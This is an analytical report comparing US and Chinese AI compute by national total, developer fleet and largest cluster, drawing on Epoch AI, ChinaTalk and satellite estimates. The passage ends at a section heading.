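Data centers networked to work as a unified whole count as one. Judging by the threshold alone, a Chinese company could rent 700 H200s at each of 100 unconnected data centers, if it were the only Chinese customer at each. It would have 70,000 chips without crossing the threshold anywhere, but its largest cluster would have only 700.

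The rule's threshold of 760 chips is about 1/370 of the 280,000 in the IAPS calculation, so a rule written only to stop frontier training could have set it far higher. A threshold this low also restricts Chinese companies that want to rent chips to serve users. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, states a broader purpose as well, which is to bring the controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

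Such a limit would be much harder to enforce inside China. IAPS argues that exporters can't confirm where chips are once they have entered the country, because companies can quietly redirect them. CNAS suggests that the US government could require chips to report their location, and notes that Nvidia has reportedly developed technology that begins to make this possible. Without location reporting, the US government can limit China's largest cluster of American chips only by limiting how many China gets in total. To guarantee that China couldn't build a cluster of 280,000 H200s, it would have to keep total H200 sales to the country below that number.

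## The case for comparing what one developer can use

Companies train models, and what a company can train depends on all the chips it can use, not just those in its largest cluster. Suppose two developers each have a cluster of 500,000 chips, and each needs 400,000 chips to serve users and run experiments. The first has no other chips, so it can spare only 100,000 for training its next model. The second rents another 400,000 elsewhere, so it can train its next model on all 500,000 chips in its cluster. A comparison of largest clusters would rank the two as equal. A national total would include the extra 400,000 chips, but that total would be the same if a third company had rented them instead.

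The third measure, a developer's fleet, does distinguish these cases. It also matches how companies make decisions, because the developer divides its chips among training runs, experiments and users. Anthropic has built software that assigns each job to one of several types of chip at several cloud providers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), a report on the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. Such software lets a developer use its scattered chips almost as a single pool for jobs that fit at one site.

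### From gigawatts to chips

Developers rarely disclose how many chips they use. OpenAI comes closest by publishing the power capacity of its data centers, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert those figures into numbers of chips. Because OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales about three months earlier, to allow for installation.

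By the end of 2025, that gives OpenAI about 1.48 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for every chip of the newer Blackwell generation. With its share of the surrounding computing equipment, a Hopper chip needs about 1,453 watts and a Blackwell about 2,090. The Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100e. One Blackwell and 1.48 Hoppers therefore come to:

> power: 2,090 + 1.48 × 1,453 ≈ 4,240 watts
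>
> compute: 2.53 + 1.48 × 1 ≈ 4.0 H100e

Dividing OpenAI's capacity by that power gives its fleet:

> 1.9 billion watts ÷ 4,240 watts × 4.0 H100e ≈ 1.8 million H100e

Epoch AI's full model, which includes some older and less efficient chips, gives 1.74 million H100e. The biggest uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by capacity. If its figures include the power for cooling and the rest of the building, the fleet would be just over 1 million H100e, but Epoch AI gives this reading a 10% chance. Separately, OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which supports the higher figure because it implies about 1.64 million H100e at the rental prices of the time.

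The figure for Anthropic comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, sent to investors in April 2026. It put Anthropic's 2025 capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, as Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI was arguing that Anthropic was short of compute, so it had little reason to exaggerate the figure. About half of that power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Blackwells, and Epoch AI estimates the total at 1.19 million H100e. Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet. It reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing as OpenAI did in 2025, while the memo gives it 74% of OpenAI's power. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could each explain some of the difference.

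Estimating the fleet of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, takes more guesswork because Google also rents chips to customers and uses them for services such as ad recommendations. Google has said that its cloud business used about half of its AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

> 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

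Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation, so DeepMind's share comes to nearly 1.6 million. The table gives the medians for all five developers from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which updated its May estimates in September.

| Developer | Fleet at the end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
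| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These intervals are too wide to show whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute, but they do show that no single company was using most of America's chips. In May, Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. OpenAI's share was therefore 10% to 15%. The five medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million and 51% of 12 million. Longer installation times would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta, so the five together probably used less than half.

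Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and much of it went to cloud customers or to recommending posts and ads.

The fleets may eventually account for most of the national total. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, and the world's about threefold. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies with 20% of the world's compute kept growing that much faster than the rest, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. But they couldn't keep up that pace for long without a much larger expansion of chip production.

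### How Anthropic came to rent Colossus

In early 2026, Anthropic needed more chips. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, and it had begun to ration Claude, its AI model. Alderson (2026) describes in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* how Anthropic counted use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily against subscribers' limits.

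SpaceX had acquired the two Colossus sites in its February merger with xAI and was willing to rent out chips. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX's engineers had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of network delays and mismatched chips. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the company rented out the site simply because it had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

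On May 6, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. It ended its peak-hour restriction the same day and said the new chips would help it serve subscribers.

By June the deal had grown to cover about 325,000 GPUs across both Colossus sites, for $1.25 billion a month. By October Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments reaching about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. These terms come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings.

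An owner-based ranking leaves out all of this. In mid-2026 SpaceX owned all of the about 1.4 million H100e at the two sites. Anthropic owned very little. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started.

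To count by user instead, start with the 325,000 GPUs in the June terms. Colossus 1 has about 230,000 of them, worth about 280,000 H100e, so the other 95,000 must be at Colossus 2. If those are Blackwells, they add about 240,000 H100e. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, grew by around 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026. Adding all this to Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 gives:

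| Mid-2026, H100e | Counted by owner | Counted by user |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 1.4 million | about 0.9 million |
| Anthropic | almost none | about 1.9 million |

Anthropic's total is rough because it starts from the 1.19 million estimate, but Anthropic would fall behind SpaceX only if that estimate were far too high. SpaceX would still have the largest cluster, with about 860,000 H100e left at Colossus 2 after the rental, against about 670,000 at Rainier. SpaceX could therefore attempt the larger single run, even though Anthropic could do about twice as much work overall.

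The rental didn't change the national total or the country's largest cluster, but it gave Anthropic more chips to serve its users, which could free other chips for training.

### What Chinese developers can use

Epoch AI's explorer covers only American developers so far. Its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) attributes this to how far its research has progressed, not to its priorities. The available figures for China cover parts of fleets or things other than AI chips.

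ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, probably has the largest Chinese fleet. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a SemiAnalysis survey of more than 1,000 data centers, estimates that ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of China's delivered data center capacity and rents nearly all of the capacity it occupies. The survey puts the national total at over 24 gigawatts, so ByteDance's share would be nearly 5 gigawatts. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts, because the survey covers all data centers, including those full of ordinary servers.

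A better guess starts from China's AI chips. If China has about 10% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide, it has about 2 million. If ByteDance uses a fifth of those as well, its fleet in China is about 400,000 H100e, less than a quarter of OpenAI's. The gap between the largest fleets would be a little over 4 to 1, smaller than the 7 to 1 gap in national totals or the 14 to 1 gap in largest sites. If ByteDance uses two fifths of China's AI chips, the gap is only about 2 to 1. ByteDance's share of AI chips may be quite different from its share of data center space, and the calculation leaves out any compute it rents abroad. Still, China may be closer to the US by this measure than by the other two, because several large developers divide up America's compute.

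The best clue to DeepSeek's compute is a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in July 2026. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators and that these were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips (Cunningham, 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). That is about 10,000 to 12,000 H100 equivalents, depending on whether one converts Liang's Nvidia figure or counts the Huawei chips as 910Cs. OpenAI's fleet is roughly 150 times as large.

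The ratio overstates the gap, perhaps greatly, because DeepSeek has other chips. Cunningham thinks the Huawei accelerators could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current users and much of the work after pretraining, but DeepSeek still appears to keep Nvidia chips for its most important training runs. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, seems to do the same. For Moonshot, Cunningham estimates the size of a training run rather than the fleet, and finds that a 90-day pretraining run for Kimi K3 would take about 27,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. However, the final run may be a fifth or less of the total work on a model.

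Companies outside the best-known labs can have sizable clusters too. Meituan, known mainly for food delivery, says it trained a model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham infers from the chips' memory that they were similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B. If the chips ran at the range of speeds You and colleagues found for the 910B, the cluster would equal about 14,000 to 20,000 H100e, more than DeepSeek's entire Huawei allocation.

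Alibaba's spending gives only a rough idea of how much computing power it has. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on capital investments in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Everlyn and colleagues. That money pays for buildings and ordinary servers as well as AI chips. Alibaba also rents out computing power to other companies, so even a full count of its chips wouldn't show how many its own AI developers can use.

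### Secret contracts and short leases

Satellite images can show a data center but not the contracts for renting it. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it didn't have to file its agreements with Anthropic, partly because either company could end them on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors notes that SpaceX's later reports refer only to a "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

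Even a known price leaves the number of chips uncertain. Under the June terms, Anthropic was paying about $3,800 a month per GPU, and at that rate its $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 GPUs. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about $8,400 each. At that rate, the same spending by Anthropic would rent only about 370,000. Newer chips cost more to rent, so an outsider who doesn't know which ones Anthropic gets could be wrong about the number by a factor of two.

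A developer's fleet can also shrink quickly, and it may include chips that the developer couldn't keep in a shortage. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic received $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its spending on compute and infrastructure. Either side can give notice on one of the SpaceX agreements from January 2027 and on the other from March, so Anthropic could lose all of that capacity by the end of May. Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop competing AI products, and Forlini reports that its prospectus warns they could put their own needs first.

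Leases can also cross borders. If a data center in a third country replaces a Chinese tenant with an American one, the same chips then count toward an American company's fleet instead of a Chinese company's. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access applies its threshold to each data center, whereas a fleet limit would add up everything a Chinese company rents. To enforce it, officials would need to see the contracts of every cloud company involved, including foreign ones.

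Governments could also pool their countries' compute. America has 72% of the 16 million H100e in operation, which is between six and seven times OpenAI's fleet. If both countries pooled everything, the gap would be 7 to 1, as in the national totals. If only China did, its combined fleet would about equal OpenAI's at the end of 2025. That is a smaller American lead than Berg and Ho's estimate implied, because OpenAI's share of American compute in the new figures is smaller than the largest project's share in their study.

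## How much AI compute the United States and China have

Neither country has a public register of AI chips, so every national total is an estimate. Analysts have based their estimates on chipmakers' sales, customs records, lists of known clusters, the sum of China's chip supplies from different sources, and the amount of computing that China's AI industry seems to need. The more complete estimates give the United States about five to eight times as much compute as China. Much of that spread comes from whether analysts assign a chip to the country where it is located, the country whose companies own it, or the country whose companies use it.

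### Sales, customs records and known clusters

Chip sales are the firmest starting point. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter, and Epoch AI combines that with estimated prices and the mix of chips Nvidia was shipping:

> chips sold = revenue from AI computing ÷ average price per chip

Epoch AI can check the result because Nvidia has disclosed that it shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025. Counting each Blackwell as 2.5 H100e, these chips total 11.5 million H100e, more than half of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. But sales figures don't show where the chips ended up. A company in Taiwan might build a chip into a server and ship it to a data center in Malaysia, which then rents it to a developer in Beijing.

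Epoch AI combined customs records, which can track servers across borders, with domestic production figures to get the shares behind the 7 to 1 ratio, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China since 2022. But customs records only cover what traders declare, and two countries can record the same trade very differently. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

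Lists of known clusters depend even more on what people choose to reveal. For its older database of GPU clusters, Epoch AI searched the web for terms like "AI supercomputer" and used a language model to extract cluster names from the results. It then added entries from public rankings and rental marketplaces, and looked up each cluster by hand. In May 2025, the United States had 75% of the listed computing power and China had 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1.

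The list covered only 10% to 20% of world capacity as of March 2025, so those shares are right only if it covered about the same proportion of each country's compute. Epoch AI believed the distribution was broadly representative. But if the list had included 20% of American compute and 10% of Chinese compute, the true gap would have been 2.5 to 1. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese entries as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Outsiders can't check the Chinese entries because the public version omits names and rounds figures to one significant digit.

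The later customs estimate of China's share is lower, at 10%, but this doesn't show that the share fell, because the customs estimate covers all chips since 2022 and the earlier figure covers a sample of clusters at one date.

Comparing the two countries' totals from different dates can distort the gap, because computing capacity is growing quickly. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about 80% every six months, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If both countries' capacity grew at that rate, comparing China's total in April with America's in October would make a 5 to 1 American lead look like 9 to 1.

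### China's supply, source by source

The most detailed public estimate for China is the one ChinaTalk published in April 2026. It adds up four sources of supply.

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote compute | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
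| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports are the most certain part because the sellers are public companies. Chinese customers bought Nvidia's A100 until October 2022, then the A800 and H800 until October 2023, then the H20 until April 2025. The H20 makes up almost half of the legal total in H100e. AMD's chips add only about 22,000.

Huawei supplied 78% of the compute from chips made in China, about 700,000 H100e from 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. The next largest supplier, Alibaba's chip business T-Head, contributed about 70,000 H100e. ChinaTalk considers these figures more reliable than those for chips that were smuggled or accessed remotely. But the figures are based on the chips' rated speeds, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always reach those speeds.

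According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, measured by rated speed. ChinaTalk's figures also put Huawei ahead if only legal sales are counted, with Nvidia's at about 440,000 H100e. If nearly all the smuggled chips are also Nvidia's, its total rises to about 890,000 H100e, which puts it ahead of Huawei.

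Remote compute is the largest item and the least certain in absolute terms. ChinaTalk began with clusters that serve Chinese companies in Southeast Asia, especially one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. It then used tender documents and other reports to estimate how much Chinese companies rent in American, European and other Asian data centers, and scaled up the result to allow for undiscovered deals. None of the four major American cloud providers would tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves Chinese firms.

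*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts Chinese companies' remote compute between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, a range that shows how little is known. The upper figure is the compute left after American labs have rented theirs, so it is more of a ceiling than an estimate. It would be almost half of all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. According to the post, the true figure is likely near 670,000 if press reports are accurate.

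Data center leases provide a rough check on ChinaTalk's estimate. Everlyn and colleagues expect the capacity that China's largest cloud companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, which implies around 2 gigawatts now. OpenAI's fleet uses about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, 2 gigawatts used entirely for AI chips would power about 1.8 million H100e, the top of ChinaTalk's range. Some of the leased capacity must go to ordinary servers, but the lease figure also excludes hundreds of thousands of GPUs that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds. ChinaTalk's median of about 1 million H100e is therefore at least plausible.

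ChinaTalk's range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, is probably too wide for a 90% interval. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the low ends and the high ends of the four component estimates, so the true total would reach either end only if all four estimates were far off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives 2.2 to 4.0 million. The top of that range is still nearly twice the bottom, and smuggled and remote chips account for almost all of its upper half.

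### Two estimates of smuggling

For 2024, ChinaTalk used the median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* and counted each chip as a full H100e. For 2025, it ran its own simulation, which gave a median of 312,000 H100e. It had raised that median by 30%, from 240,000, after American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

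Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) arrives at a higher figure, 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It approaches the trade from both ends. On the export side, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations that together allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of this. Epoch AI then reduced the figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and scaled it up for smuggling that nobody caught. In simplified form:

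> smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The detection rate affects the smuggling estimate most, and it is mostly a guess. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10% to 80%. If 200,000 of the alleged H100e arrived, total smuggling would be 2 million H100e at a detection rate of 10%, 800,000 at 25%, and 250,000 at 80%. With all the uncertainties included, the median export-side estimate is about 530,000.

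On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found sellers openly advertising banned chips, which is legal within China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through such dealers. The resulting estimate is about 700,000 H100e over both years.

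The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the dealer estimate, even though Epoch AI gave more weight to the export estimate. This is because both distributions have long upper tails, so averaging random draws from them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, which would be fully justified only if the two estimates had independent errors, but some of the same cases appear in both.

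Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled into China, 23% more than ChinaTalk's estimate of 378,000. The gap widens to 47% in H100e because Epoch AI thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

The mismatch in the Malaysian trade data fits either estimate. If the missing $3.2 billion of exports consisted of servers at the same price per H100e as in the Supermicro case, they would contain about 180,000 H100e. Some of these may be chips that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting from its Malaysian data centers, so adding them all to the total could count some chips twice.

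Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's raises the estimated compute inside China from 1.8 million to 2.0 million H100e. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's interval would give totals of 1.7 million and 3.0 million.

### Working back from demand

A second ChinaTalk estimate starts with how much computing China's AI industry needs, rather than with chips. ChinaTalk added up the needs of chatbots, business use, video generation, recommendation algorithms, surveillance and other uses, and concluded that serving them takes about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Business customers are the largest item, at about 50,000 H100e. Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100e in total.

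Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, for example at night. ChinaTalk assumed they are busy 55% of the time, so China would need about 431,000 H100e for inference. To estimate training needs, ChinaTalk started from the chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised them by half because it suspected underreporting, and extended the result to other developers. The total was 298 million H100e-hours a year, which would require 128,000 H100e if training clusters ran for four months a year at 80% utilization.

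The two pools come to about 558,000 H100e. To get from there to all the chips China has, ChinaTalk assumed that only 20% of the whole fleet is working at any moment, since many chips are in transit, newly installed or in reserve:

> 558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

This matches the supply estimate, and ChinaTalk says the two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished. But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 20% comes from conversations and figures others have proposed. Using 10% instead would give 5.6 million, and using 30% would give 1.9 million.

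The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. If 20% is the share of chips working at a given moment, the number to divide by it is the number of chips working at that moment. That is 237,000 for inference plus, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training:

> (237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million H100e

This is half of ChinaTalk's result. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that its two methods converged on roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e. That range covers only the two central estimates, and the uncertainty in each is much larger. The supply count is more trustworthy because at least part of it is based on company filings.

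### By location, owner or user

The table combines ChinaTalk's components with Epoch AI's shares to compare the counting rules. It starts with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and applies the American share of 72%, though that share covers a somewhat longer period.

| Counting rule | United States (H100e) | China (H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | 14.4 million | 1.8 million | 8 to 1 |
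| Owner's home country | at least 14.2 million | 1.8 million | about 8 to 1 or more |
| User's home country, with the American total unchanged | 14.4 million | 2.8 million | 5 to 1 |
| User's home country, if American companies use all other chips | 17.2 million | 2.8 million | 6 to 1 |

Under the location rule, remote compute doesn't count as Chinese. The US–China ratio would be about 7 to 1 using Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, and between 5 to 1 and 9 to 1 across that estimate's interval.

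Counting compute by owner gives almost the same answer. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, or 14.2 million H100e, not counting smaller American owners. McGuire found that Chinese companies don't appear to own large AI clusters abroad, so the Chinese figure doesn't change.

Only counting compute by user changes the gap much. It adds about 1 million H100e to China's total, some of which may need to be subtracted from the US total. If all the remote chips were in the United States, the ratio would fall slightly further, to 4.7 to 1. If remote compute is only 670,000 H100e, the ratio would be 5.8 to 1.

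Counting compute by location is better for estimating what China could requisition in a war, because Beijing can't seize servers in Johor. If the aim is to estimate what Chinese companies can do in peacetime, counting it by user is better, although ChinaTalk doubts that chips accessed remotely are much use for large-scale training.

A stockpile in Hong Kong is hard to classify under any of the rules. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing had let some H200s in, and several large internet companies had each received around 10,000, but it had not approved large-scale imports. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. At one H100e per H200, counting the stockpile would raise the compute located in China by a third, although nobody is using the chips while they are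 in storage.

### Remote compute after November 2026

The US rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19, 2026, is based on the user, not the location. Morrison Foerster explains that it also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance counts as Chinese.

To keep all 1.03 million H100 equivalents in ChinaTalk's figure without licenses, Chinese companies would have to spread them over about 1,350 unlinked data centers, each just below the licensing threshold of about 760 H200s.

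The rule also covers chips already abroad if their use changes, so an operator can't import them for a local customer and later switch them to a Chinese one. Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat mainly to operators that expect to buy more American chips. The rule also adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

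In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably for training (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. After the government announced the new rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips at a data center in Indonesia (The Information, *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*).

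The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The article also gives a late-October market price of $7.72 an hour for an Nvidia B300, a Blackwell chip. At that price, the $150 million would have rented about 2,200 B300s for a year, or roughly 5,500 H100e, which is about seven times the new threshold.

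If Moonshot's forecast is right, the company depends on foreign chips more than most Chinese developers do. By ChinaTalk's figures, remote compute is 36% of the compute available to Chinese companies. If release times depended only on compute, and Moonshot used the average share of remote compute, losing that 36% would stretch a six-month interval to a little over nine months. But the forecast comes from unnamed sources, and compute isn't the only constraint on Chinese developers. Moonshot's competitor Z.AI has missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The new rule could delay that release further, into 2027.

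The rule could also change the ratio of national totals. If Chinese companies lost all their remote compute, the gap by user would widen from about 5:1 to 8:1, the same as the gap by location. If American companies took over all those chips, it could reach 8.5:1. Data centers in Asia have already begun approaching American clients. The gap by location wouldn't change, because the chips would stay in places like Johor regardless of who rented them.

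### Why other totals don't match

A reader of ChinaTalk's estimate asked how it fits with a Chinese government speech from March 2026, which reportedly put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS (1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second) at the end of 2025. The reader didn't give the numerical precision, which is needed to convert the figure to H100e.

| If the official figure is in | H100's peak speed (operations per second) | China's total (H100e) |
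|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.8 million |
| 16-bit operations | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 million |
| 32-bit matrix operations | 0.5 × 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million |

The official figure is most likely in 16-bit operations, because that reading is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e for chips inside China. The other two readings fall outside the range of 1.1 million to 3.0 million that comes from adding up ChinaTalk's low estimates and its high estimates. This doesn't prove the figure is in 16-bit operations, since officials may also have counted different chips. If it is, it supports the view that China has between 1.5 and 2 million H100e on its own territory.

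A RAND study seems to suggest that the United States has far less compute than these estimates imply. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) puts American operational capacity at roughly 1.4 million H100e at the beginning of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million by then. America's 72% share of the 12 to 16 million H100e in operation worldwide would be 8.6 to 11.5 million, and RAND's figure is 12% to 16% of that amount.

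RAND's figure can't include every American AI chip. The study also projects capacity to 2030 from confirmed and likely projects, so the figure is probably a sum of sites that researchers have identified. It is still useful for the study's comparison with Europe, which the study puts at 123,000 H100e, as long as coverage is similar for the United States and Europe. Comparing it with ChinaTalk's 2.8 million for China would lead to the wrong conclusion that China had twice as much compute as the United States.

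The gap looks much smaller when measured in electric power than in chips. Everlyn and colleagues estimate data center capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026 and over 24 gigawatts in China, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. They say other published estimates of China's capacity differ 15-fold. Huawei's less efficient chips account for part of the difference between the power gap and the compute gap, since an H100e at Horinger uses almost twice as much power as one in OpenAI's fleet.

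A bigger problem is that most of the power in these totals isn't for AI chips. Even at Horinger's 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, the 1.8 million H100e inside China would need only about 3.8 gigawatts, less than a sixth of the country's data center capacity. The American chips in operation at the end of 2025 would need 9 to 13 gigawatts at OpenAI's rate, about a fifth of the American total. The remaining capacity serves ordinary computing or has no tenant. Everlyn and colleagues describe high vacancy in China alongside a shortage of AI capacity.

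Power is better evidence of how quickly China could start using more chips. Chinese builders routinely deliver a 100-megawatt data center in under 12 months. If China could get the kind of chips OpenAI uses, a data center that size could hold about 90,000 H100e of them.

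## How large the biggest clusters are in each country

The largest AI site measured in the United States has about 12 times as much computing power as the largest measured in China. This compares whole sites, and outsiders don't know how much of either one works as a single cluster. Analysts study one site at a time, mostly from satellite photographs, and Cottier and Bye's work on Huawei's Horinger campus shows how much they can learn this way.

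### From cooling towers to chips at Horinger

Builders began clearing land in three zones at Horinger in October 2023. The three-story buildings in all three zones look nearly identical, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power as average servers in the same space, so they need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the North zone probably has no powerful AI chips and left it out. That left four finished buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South.

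The next step was to estimate how much power those buildings can use. Almost all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. An analyst can therefore work out the most power the computers could use by counting the cooling units and adding up how much heat each can handle. For example, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) counted 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 in September 2025 and estimated that they could support 200 megawatts, or about 1.65 megawatts each. Cottier and Bye's count at Horinger gave 286 megawatts for the four buildings.

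A finished building may not be running yet. Three of the four buildings showed signs of activity, such as water vapor above a cooling tower or colored "ghosts" around the fans. The ghosts appear because a satellite camera can record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a moving fan blade shows up in a different place in each color. The fourth building showed no such signs, but a local government notice recorded its completion in September 2026. Epoch AI allows three more months for installing servers, which gives an opening date of about December 22.

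A running building may also have empty racks. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported occupancy rate for the Horinger New Area, the development zone that contains the campus:

> all four buildings: 286 megawatts × 0.76 ≈ 217 megawatts
>
> the three in operation: about 170 megawatts

No photograph shows which chips are in the racks. Cottier and Bye assumed that each building received the mix of Ascend chips that Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. The first building opened in June 2025, so it got mostly 910Cs and some older 910Bs. The other two got only 910Cs. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the surrounding equipment, 170 megawatts is enough for about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs come to:

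> 105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100e

The 910Bs bring the total to about 81,000 after rounding. Cottier and Bye checked this estimate against Huawei's sales. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have about 11% of them, which is believable for a flagship site. This check could only rule out an impossible result, since a share of 5% or 20% would also have been believable.

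### How far the 14 to 1 ratio could move

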